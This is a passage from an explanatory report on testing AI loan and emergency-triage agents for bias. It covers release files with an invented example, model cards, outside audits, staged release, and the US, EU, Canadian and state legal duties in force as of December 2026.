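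The closest evidence of real harm comes from an older kind of system, the spending-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues investigated. When selecting real patients for extra care, it put White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. The study measured the Black patients' loss of access to this service but didn't track how it affected their health. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes other failures of deployed medical AI, such as a widely used sepsis predictor that performed poorly at its standard alert settings, but this example shows inaccuracy, not bias.

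A single hospital would struggle to detect even a real harm in its injury figures. Suppose an agent has the same bias as DeepSeek, so that 44 more of every 1,000 patients get a less urgent level when presented as women than when presented as men. If nurses correct half of those cases and the delay injures one in 100 of the rest, the agent injures about one extra woman in 4,500. The hospital could see much sooner whether women had begun to wait longer than men with the same complaint and vital signs after it introduced the agent, and how often nurses overrode the agent for each group.

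## Documenting the tests and opening them to outside audit

A hospital can tell that women have begun to wait longer only if it recorded how long they waited before it introduced the agent. Similarly, unless someone records which version of the agent passed its tests, on which cases and by what limits, nobody can later tell whether it has got worse, and an outsider can't check the tests.

### What a release file contains

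A release file describes the agent, its tests and the decision to release it. This example for the loan agent uses invented results. The lender chose the limits before running the tests, and the agent passes a test only if the whole 95% confidence interval, shown in brackets, falls within the limit.

| Entry | Loan agent, release 2.3 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Writes memos and recommendations on home mortgages for an underwriter, who decides. Not for business loans, or for refusals without review. |
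| Versions | Language model: vendor's version of October 6, 2026. Scoring model: 4.1. Instructions and tools: 12. Policy manual: November 2026. Settings as in live use. |
| Data origins | Scoring model: the lender's own loans from 2015 to 2023, with no outcomes for refused applicants. Language model: mostly web text, which the developer hasn't described in detail. |
| Groups and cases | 500 matched pairs of men's files and 500 of women's, with distinctively White or Black names. Half the files are near the cut-off. |
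| Noise floor | The decision changed in 9% of pairs of identical files, and in 10% when the name changed. |
| Approvals (limit: a gap of 3 points) | Pass. White men 61.0%, Black men 60.6%, White women 61.8%, Black women 61.4%. Gap by race: 0.4 points (−1.6 to 2.4). |
| Interest rate (limit: 0.05 points) | Pass. Rates 0.01 points higher for Black names (−0.01 to 0.03). |
| Requests for extra documents (limit: 3 points) | Fail. 20% of files with White names and 24% with Black names. Gap: 4.0 points (1.7 to 6.3). |
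| Known gaps | No tests of age, disability, other ethnic groups or files in Spanish. Too few pairs to confirm the approval limit for men and women separately. |
| Retest | After any change to a listed version, after a credible complaint, and at least once a year. |
| Decision | Don't release. Give the agent a fixed list of documents for each type of income, then repeat all the tests. |

A lender that tested only approvals and interest rates would have released this agent. The failed result should stay in the file after the repair so that the next team to change the instructions knows what went wrong.

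The entry on known gaps is the easiest to leave out. Without it, a reader may assume that the agent treats older applicants fairly, even though nobody tested whether it does.

A file for the emergency agent would need some different entries, including missed emergencies by group, who set the clinical reference standard, and the cases where the answer should change with the patient's sex or age. It should also name the hospitals whose records the developer used, since a tool can perform much worse at other hospitals.

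### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Most of these entries come from older kinds of document. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with answers to standard questions, such as why someone collected it, who is in it and what it shouldn't be used for. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where even simple components come with a datasheet. A datasheet for the lender's loan files would include a warning that the files don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

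Mitchell and colleagues did the same for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that gives the model's intended use and its test results, broken down by group and by combinations of groups. System cards extend this to a whole product, which may include filters, tools and instructions as well as a model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and the large AI companies now release long system cards with their main models, though many of these are mostly about the model itself.

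### What developers disclose about bias

Few developers publish tests of their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with the developers. They looked for eight kinds of information on each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

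Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself.

An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public record of tests, and the developer may have run some without publishing them. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, and only four of them sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised agents and agents used only within a company, so it wouldn't cover a bank's loan agent or a hospital's triage agent.

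Information about bias is even scarcer. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent does cover fairness, using established benchmarks. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives scores on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model gives stereotyped answers. Such scores can reveal crude bias, but a model can score very well and still be biased, as Bai and colleagues found with GPT-4.

Salesforce, which sells a platform for building business agents, describes a different approach. Its employees invented characters, such as a teacher from India who switches between English and Hindi, and talked to the agent as those characters would. The company says this led it to improve how the agent handles mixed languages and words such as "partner" and "spouse". This is a good way to find problems that nobody thought to test for. But Salesforce gives no results by group, so a bank can't tell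 how large any difference between groups was or whether it remains.

### Why a model's card can't stand in for a test of the agent

Suppose a model treats matched loan files alike, as its model card reports. A lender then gives the model a search tool, which returns a warning about undeclared cash for 5% of group A's files and 15% of group B's. If the warning lowers the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, the resulting agent approves group B 3 percentage points less often (0.10 × 30). The model card is still correct, because the model responds to the warning in the same way for both groups, but the agent is biased.

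Staufer and colleagues make the general point that an agent's behaviour depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on its model. They also describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product. The platform's developer can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. The agent will go untested for bias if each assumes the other has tested it.

The model itself may differ slightly from the one described on the model card, because a compressed copy can behave differently from a hosted one, as in the pain study by Young and Matthews.

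A card is still worth reading before a lender chooses a model, because the lender can then test first for any weakness it describes. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many businesses could learn from clear documentation of a single flaw.

### The US rule on clinical software

US hospitals are about to lose the federal rule that came closest to requiring a release file. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply as part of that software, such as a sepsis alert.

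The list in *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide from ONC, the federal health-technology office, would make a good template for documenting the tests. It covers the tool's funding, its intended patients, the criteria for including people in the training data, and how well those data represent different groups. It also covers what the developer did about bias, how fair the tool was in tests, and how often its fairness will be rechecked.

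The rule was weaker than the list suggests, because the software could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable. Those 11 include everything about outside validation, as well as fairness in the hospital's own data. A developer could therefore comply by testing fairness only on data from the same source as its training data, and the result may be a poor guide to fairness for patients elsewhere.

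The office has now repealed the requirement. The final rule takes effect on December 28, 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). It also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of these tools and to keep that work up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still abolishes the AI model card.

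The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

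That reply is convincing. A nurse with a full waiting room won't read about training data and shouldn't have to, but the committee that approves the emergency agent should read about it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

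The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies, offers a model card as a voluntary alternative. The card covers intended use, known risks and biases, training data, and measures of fairness. A shared format makes products easier to compare and saves each hospital from writing its own. But the developer fills in the card, so a hospital should ask for the test results behind the entries. The coalition designed the card partly to match the federal rule, and developers will have less reason to complete it once the rule is gone.

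### What auditors can find with each kind of access

An outside audit can correct for a developer's optimism about its own product. The audit's findings depend on what the developer and the user of the agent let the auditor see.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss | Who usually pays, and who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Different answers to matched cases | The step that caused the difference, and gaps among real applicants | Researchers, journalists or possible buyers pay. They can publish unless the terms of use forbid it. |
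| Logs and data | Gaps among real applicants, unequal requests for documents, and rules that shut out a group | Why the model reacted as it did, and anything the logs omit | The bank or hospital pays, or a regulator does. The contract or the law settles publication. |
| Model internals | Whether the model holds information about race or sex, and whether changing it changes decisions | Bias from the bank's own documents, tools and staff | The model's developer usually pays, and a confidentiality agreement often limits publication. |

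More access isn't always more useful. An auditor who studied only the model's internals, however closely, would have missed Earnest's immigration rule. For a loan agent, an auditor should normally ask for logs and the ability to replay cases before the model's internals.

Records from Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to review treatment requests, show what logs can add to outside testing. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. Staff therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't. An outsider who submitted test requests would have seen only the final decisions. The totals don't compare groups of patients, but auditors could use the same records to do so if they include each patient's group. The figures are public only because of a lawsuit over the programme's records.

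An auditor paid by the lender it audits has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for another contract. One remedy is to share control of the appointment, as Upstart did when it chose its monitor with two advocacy groups. Another is to agree on publication before the tests begin. The contract could let the lender remove personal data and narrowly defined trade secrets within 30 days, but not delay or rewrite the findings.

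### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year, and requires them to publish information about the audit, as the city's enforcement commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the city council. Enforcement began in July 2023. The audits compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

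For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, and a website visitor can't tell whether they decided correctly.

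In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The state also criticised how the city handled complaints, kept records and checked the bias audits. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

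This is good evidence that a mandate achieves little if employers can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, since the city never really enforced its mandate. It also doesn't show whether the audited tools became fairer.

A similar law for lending would need to cover more than agents that replace human judgment. Otherwise, a bank could exempt its loan agent by pointing to the underwriter who reads the agent's memo. A public register of every agent that prepares credit decisions would help more, because inspectors could then see which banks hadn't filed an audit.

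### Releasing an agent in stages and testing it again

Even a thorough test can miss problems that appear only with real applicants or patients. A staged release limits the harm by starting with close supervision and loosening it as evidence builds up.

Suppose an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical ones. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From patient 501 on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

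The design suits a low-risk treatment, but counting patients in total is a poor way to check for bias. If a group makes up 10% of patients, the first 100 patients would include about ten of its members. Even if the AI made no mistakes with those ten, its true error rate for the group could be as high as 26%, because at that rate the chance of ten correct decisions in a row is still 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. After 500 patients, with no mistakes among the 50 or so from the group, the upper limit would still be 6%. This matters for acne treatment, for example, because redness can be harder to see on dark skin.

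The hospital could avoid this by counting each group separately. The emergency agent might first assign levels that nobody uses while nurses work as usual. It could then advise nurses on one shift, and move to the next stage only after the hospital had reviewed, say, 100 patients from every group it tracked. For very small groups this could take years, so the hospital would have to rely more on matched cases.

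The hospital also needs to decide in advance what would make it return to the previous stage. Otherwise, the people who have spent months installing the agent will decide how much bias is too much after seeing the results.

A good test result may no longer hold after the model changes. If a vendor updates its model every two months, an annual audit covers one version in six. A contract can require notice of updates, and the lender can watch for changes by rerunning the same 200 files every week. With a noise floor of 9%, about 18 decisions will normally differ from an earlier run. If 40 do, something has probably changed, even if the vendor announced nothing. The lender can use the rerun to decide when to repeat the full test, which is still needed to find out whether the change affects one group more than another.

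### Trade secrets, privacy, gaming and cost

Most of a release file can be published without giving away trade secrets, although vendors often object to disclosure on those grounds. A lender can publish approval rates by group without revealing the agent's instructions or the scoring model's inputs. Upstart's monitor published four reports, including a disagreement with the company about accuracy, and the model stayed private. Vendors have a stronger objection when an auditor wants to replay cases or inspect the model itself. A confidentiality agreement is reasonable there, as long as it protects the method and not the findings.

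Privacy is a more serious obstacle, since logs contain people's debts and diagnoses. Testing with invented matched cases avoids this problem. For real records, the auditor can work on the bank's own computers and take away only totals. But very small totals can identify people, and they are usually left out, which removes the smallest groups from the report. Combining several quarters of data is often better, though it delays the results.

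A developer could also game an audit by tuning its agent to the test cases, which is a reason to replace the cases regularly and keep some secret. The AgentFairBench leaderboard assigns results different verification levels, and Morla and colleagues designed the levels to look different so that readers don't take every score as equally well checked.

Keeping the test cases secret doesn't stop a lender from commissioning several audits and publishing only the best result. If an unfair agent has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by luck, a lender that commissions five independent audits has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass to publish. Registering each audit before it starts would expose this, because outsiders could see that four reports were missing.

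A simple test like AgentFairBench is almost free, but testing a working agent costs more because each run can involve many calls. Morla and colleagues cite a project that spent nearly $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs on other kinds of tasks, or about $1.84 per run. At that price, running both copies of 1,000 matched pairs three times each would cost about $11,000.

The computing cost is small for a bank that handles thousands of mortgages, though staff time would probably cost more. Staff have to write realistic files, have clinicians or underwriters check them, and investigate the failures. The US health department estimates that its rule will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the certification changes, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. Small banks and hospitals could share a library of test cases and split the cost of writing them. Each would still have to run the cases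 on its own agent, with its own documents and settings.

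## What the law requires before and after release

Few laws require a bank or hospital to run the tests described so far. Most laws in this area forbid a result, such as refusing someone a loan because of race, and leave the institution to work out how to avoid it. A bank therefore tests its loan agent mainly to find out whether the bank is breaking the law, and to have evidence if someone later accuses it. In 2026, US federal regulators withdrew or weakened several rules, and the EU postponed its main requirements.

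### Federal guidance on bank models

From 2011, US banks checked their models against guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued as Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

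The guidance isn't binding, and according to the bulletin, a bank won't face even supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Banks may still be wary, because the old guidance, SR 11-7, was officially voluntary too. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office judged SR 11-7 to be a rule in practice, and predicts that examiners will keep asking questions.

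The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers the loan agent's scoring model but not its language model. A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully without ever examining the part that reads applicants' names. The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

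The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with its framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since Bulletin 2026-13 covers the rest (OCC, 2026). It has 16 components, including data governance, compliance, testing and vendor risk. According to Morrison Foerster, examiners can ask whether a bank's data represent the people it serves, and whether the bank monitors rare but seriously harmful events as well as average performance.

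The framework creates no new duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But banks can learn from it what an examiner may ask, and a release file like the one for the loan agent would contain many of the answers.

A bank should classify the loan agent by what happens to the applicant. The agent's memo is an internal document, but a biased memo can change an underwriter's decision. To show that consequences matter more than sophistication, the framework gives the example of a simple agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. That is often true, but the example could lead a bank to underestimate the loan agent's risk.

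Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's main complaint is that the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending and doesn't deal with AI that rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also says the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. In an earlier report, it called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI.

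The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. The framework's guidance for examiners states that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, but also suggests that boards may set one. The complaint about explanations is weaker, because the law already requires lenders to explain refusals and the framework doesn't change that. But Better Markets is right that examiners get little help in checking whether an AI's explanation is true.

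### Giving reasons for a refusal

The duty to explain comes from Regulation B, which puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, or didn't score high enough, isn't sufficient. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but left this duty alone, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers and opposes the rewrite.)

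The rule makes no exception for AI. If replays show that the stated reason had no effect on a refusal, the lender can't defend its letter on the grounds that the agent did give that reason. Replaying a sample of refusals is therefore one of the most useful tests for legal purposes, even though no regulation mentions it.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

From 1977 until this year, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, under which an unjustified disparate impact could be illegal. The bureau's new rule, published on April 22 and effective July 21, 2026, states that the Act contains no such test.

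The bureau argues mostly from the Act's wording. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, which the bureau reads as a ban on treating people differently because of them. In its view, the words don't refer to effects, and earlier regulators relied too much on the Act's legislative history. It also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims may push lenders to balance their decisions by race, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* summarizes this reasoning and adds that courts may not accept it.

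The main counter-argument is that Congress meant the credit law to allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court allowed such claims in employment in 1971. A 1976 Senate report on the credit law said the same approach should apply there, and Congress later amended the law several times without objecting to regulators' reading of it. NCLC adds that the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly for similar reasons. Since a 2024 ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so a judge can accept either argument, whatever the bureau prefers. Borrowers can also bring their own claims under the Act and ask a court to reject the bureau's reading.

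Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart's lending model. The alliance argues that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, responded inadequately to the more than 60,000 it received, and produced a cost-benefit analysis that fell short of legal requirements. It also says the bureau skipped a required analysis of the effects on small businesses and a required panel to consult them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. That suit also challenges the rule's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging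 people from applying.

That narrower ban still applies to an agent that talks to the public. It now covers only spoken words, written words and images, and no longer a bank's choice of where to open branches. A lender is liable for statements that it "knows or should know" would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected attribute. If the loan agent's chat window told only people who write in Spanish that they will probably need a co-signer, a lender that never tested the chat in Spanish would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have known.

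### What remains illegal in lending

Disparate treatment is still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule also covers neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by group. It is unclear whether this covers inherited bias, since a language model may mark down an applicant named Jamal Washington without anyone at the bank intending it. NCLC reads the new standard as requiring proof of intentional different treatment. A court might still hold the lender responsible for its agent's decisions, and the lender's position would be much worse if it had seen the bias in a matched test and released the agent anyway.

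A lender still has good reason to test, because the rule removes disparate impact from only one of the laws that apply. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity credit and home-improvement loans, and claims based on effects are still possible under it. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court decision that allows them. Because the loan agent handles mortgages, the change to Regulation B makes less difference to this lender. It matters more for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, where state law may be the only remaining basis for a claim about effects.

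Several states do allow such claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this in a letter on the day the bureau published its rule, and Massachusetts based its settlement with Earnest partly on the company's failure to test for disparate impact.

New Jersey went further on December 15, 2025, when its civil rights division adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers home lending, housing and employment, among other areas. On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in federal court to block the rule, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The association says the rule lets challengers use national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that the gap is large or statistically significant. It also says that in housing and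 home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory practice would achieve the same goal. No judge had ruled on the association's description of the rule when Romero wrote on September 4.

The association claims that the rule violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law. It argues that the surest way for a lender to comply would be to consider race in its decisions, which federal law forbids. This is a fair objection to giving each group its own cut-off. It is less convincing against a search like the one in Upstart's monitoring, where the monitor used group data to compare models but no model used race to judge an applicant.

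An invented example shows how much the choice of law matters. Suppose the loan agent treats matched files alike but approves 70% of White applicants and 55% of Black applicants, mostly because of its limit on debt. The lender has found another way to measure debt that would narrow the gap from 15 percentage points to 10 and cost $12 a loan.

| Law | Does passing the matched test settle the matter? | What else the lender needs |
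|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the bureau now reads it | Mostly | Records showing that it chose the debt limit to predict default, and not to exclude a group |
| Fair Housing Act | No | Evidence that the debt limit serves a real business need, and an answer if a challenger argues that the $12 alternative would serve it too |
| New Jersey's rule, as the mortgage bankers describe it | No | The same evidence of need, plus its own proof that the alternative wouldn't do the job |

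A lender that works in all 50 states should probably test to the strictest standard it faces. It can then use the same approval rates, matched files and search for alternatives under every law, and it won't have to start again if a court throws out the bureau's rule.

### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, which would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced that law before it took effect, and the new one drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

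The remaining requirements mainly concern notice, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about individuals, including decisions on lending, insurance and health care. Its definition of such tools includes those that produce recommendations to guide or assist a decision, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The loan agent would therefore probably be covered even though an underwriter makes the decision, which would avoid the biggest loophole in New York City's hiring law.

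Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools. Neither a bank nor its vendor can use their contract to pass its share of the risk of a biased agent to the other, so both have a reason to want the test results before release.

### US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. In May 2024 the health department issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to an AI agent.

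The 2024 rule gave hospitals two further duties from May 1, 2025. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The emergency agent reads the patient's age and usually their sex, so the hospital would have to include it. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, and a tool that uses only postcode or past spending might escape the second duty, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

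The rule doesn't specify a test or a maximum gap. The department said that when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it would consider the hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. The third factor will carry less weight after the federal source-attributes rule ends on December 28, because developers will have to disclose less. An executive order of April 2025 directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, so a hospital should check for amendments before relying on the 2024 text. A hospital can still run matched cases and count missed emergencies by group, which would be good evidence of reasonable effort under any version of the rule.

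The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption, so a voice agent that tells callers whether their symptoms are urgent would need a separate legal analysis.

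The emergency agent is a difficult case. The FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device in its 2022 guidance, because a clinician in a hurry may not be able to check the software's reasoning. In January 2026 the agency relaxed parts of that guidance, including its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. A developer of a triage tool should ask the FDA about its product before release instead of assuming that the tool is exempt because a nurse makes the final decision.

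If software counts as a medical device, its maker usually needs FDA clearance or approval before selling it. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers of AI devices report how well the devices work in different demographic groups. The recommendation is not binding and sets no minimum score, and a device that is accurate in each group could still treat matched patients differently. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, which lets a maker update a device within agreed limits without a new application. Such a plan for the emergency agent should include repeating the bias tests.

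### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" uses. These include judging people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), assessing risk or setting prices for health and life insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Both of the imaginary agents would therefore be high-risk in the EU.

The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a decision, but the loan agent probably wouldn't qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically assessing someone's finances.

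The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it and keep its logs, and a lender or insurer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own agent has both sets of duties. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

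None of those duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them until December 2, 2027. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A triage agent that is also a medical device could fall into both categories, so its developer should plan for the earlier date.

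By August 2, 2027, the Commission also has to decide where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties. That could reduce what the AI Act requires of medical devices, though it isn't supposed to leave patients less protected.

The law also exempts systems put into service before December 2, 2027 from the high-risk duties, unless their design later changes significantly. Most agents change often, and replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, though a minor update may not. To keep the exemption for its loan agent, a bank would have to avoid significant upgrades, even ones that could make the agent fairer. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age.

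The amendments also require clearer contracts between the companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a business that builds an agent on someone else's model must get the information and technical access it needs to comply. This could help a bank that can't get logs or notice of model updates from its vendor.

Other EU laws already forbid discrimination by race or sex in services such as lending, including "indirect discrimination", which is close to disparate impact. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law, if the lender relies heavily on the score. A European lender that waits until late 2027 to test for bias could already be breaking these laws.

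### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data-protection law restricts the use of the ethnicity data that testers need to compare groups. The original AI Act gave developers of high-risk systems an exception. A new provision, Article 4a, extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI. The amendments that added Article 4a took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

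The provision covers data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Anyone who uses it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
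- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition affects the order of testing. A lender can use invented files to check whether a name changes the agent's decision, so it would struggle to justify using real ethnicity data for that. Invented files can't show whether real applicants from one group are refused more often, or whether a 10% risk score means the same thing for every group, so the lender has a good argument that it needs real ethnicity data for those questions.

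The fourth condition could hinder outside audits, since an independent auditor may count as another party. The bank's staff could run the auditor's code and hand over only totals, but the auditor would then have to trust that they ran it properly. The fifth condition makes it harder to compare results over time, because a bank that deletes its data after fixing one bias may have none left for retesting the next version, so it should at least keep the totals.

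Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require it beyond the existing duties on high-risk systems. DLA Piper expects the article to give companies a clearer route to testing credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage.

### Canada's coming rule for banks and insurers

Canada has taken nearly the opposite approach to the US bank regulators. Its federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, effective May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. It covers TD, whose mortgage agent resembles the one in these examples.

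The guideline expects each institution to keep a list of its models, including those from vendors, and rate their risks. It also expects institutions to check that the data suit the purpose, review each model before use and monitor it afterwards, with more effort for riskier models. It isn't a statute, but the regulator supervises institutions against it and can put pressure on those that fall short. The guideline is mainly about sound management and sets no limit on gaps between groups, so a Canadian bank would still have to choose its own measure of bias.

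### Duties and dates

This is the position in December 2026:

| Duty | Systems covered | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage model risk (SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13) | US banks' scoring models, but not generative or agentic AI | April 17, 2026 | Guidance |
| Answer examiners' questions about AI (OCC Bulletin 2026-54) | Mainly generative and agentic AI at national banks | November 4, 2026 | Guide for examiners, with no enforceable standards |
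| Give specific reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | All US credit decisions | In force | Binding |
| Avoid disparate treatment (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | All US credit decisions | In force | Binding. Two suits seek to restore disparate impact to Regulation B |
| Avoid unjustified disparate impact (Fair Housing Act) | US mortgages and other home loans | In force | Binding |
| Avoid unjustified disparate impact (New Jersey's rule) | Home lending and other areas in the state | Adopted December 15, 2025 | Binding, but mortgage bankers have sued |
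| Provide notice, records and human review (Colorado) | Tools that materially influence lending, insurance or health decisions | January 1, 2027 | Binding from that date, unless a court delays it |
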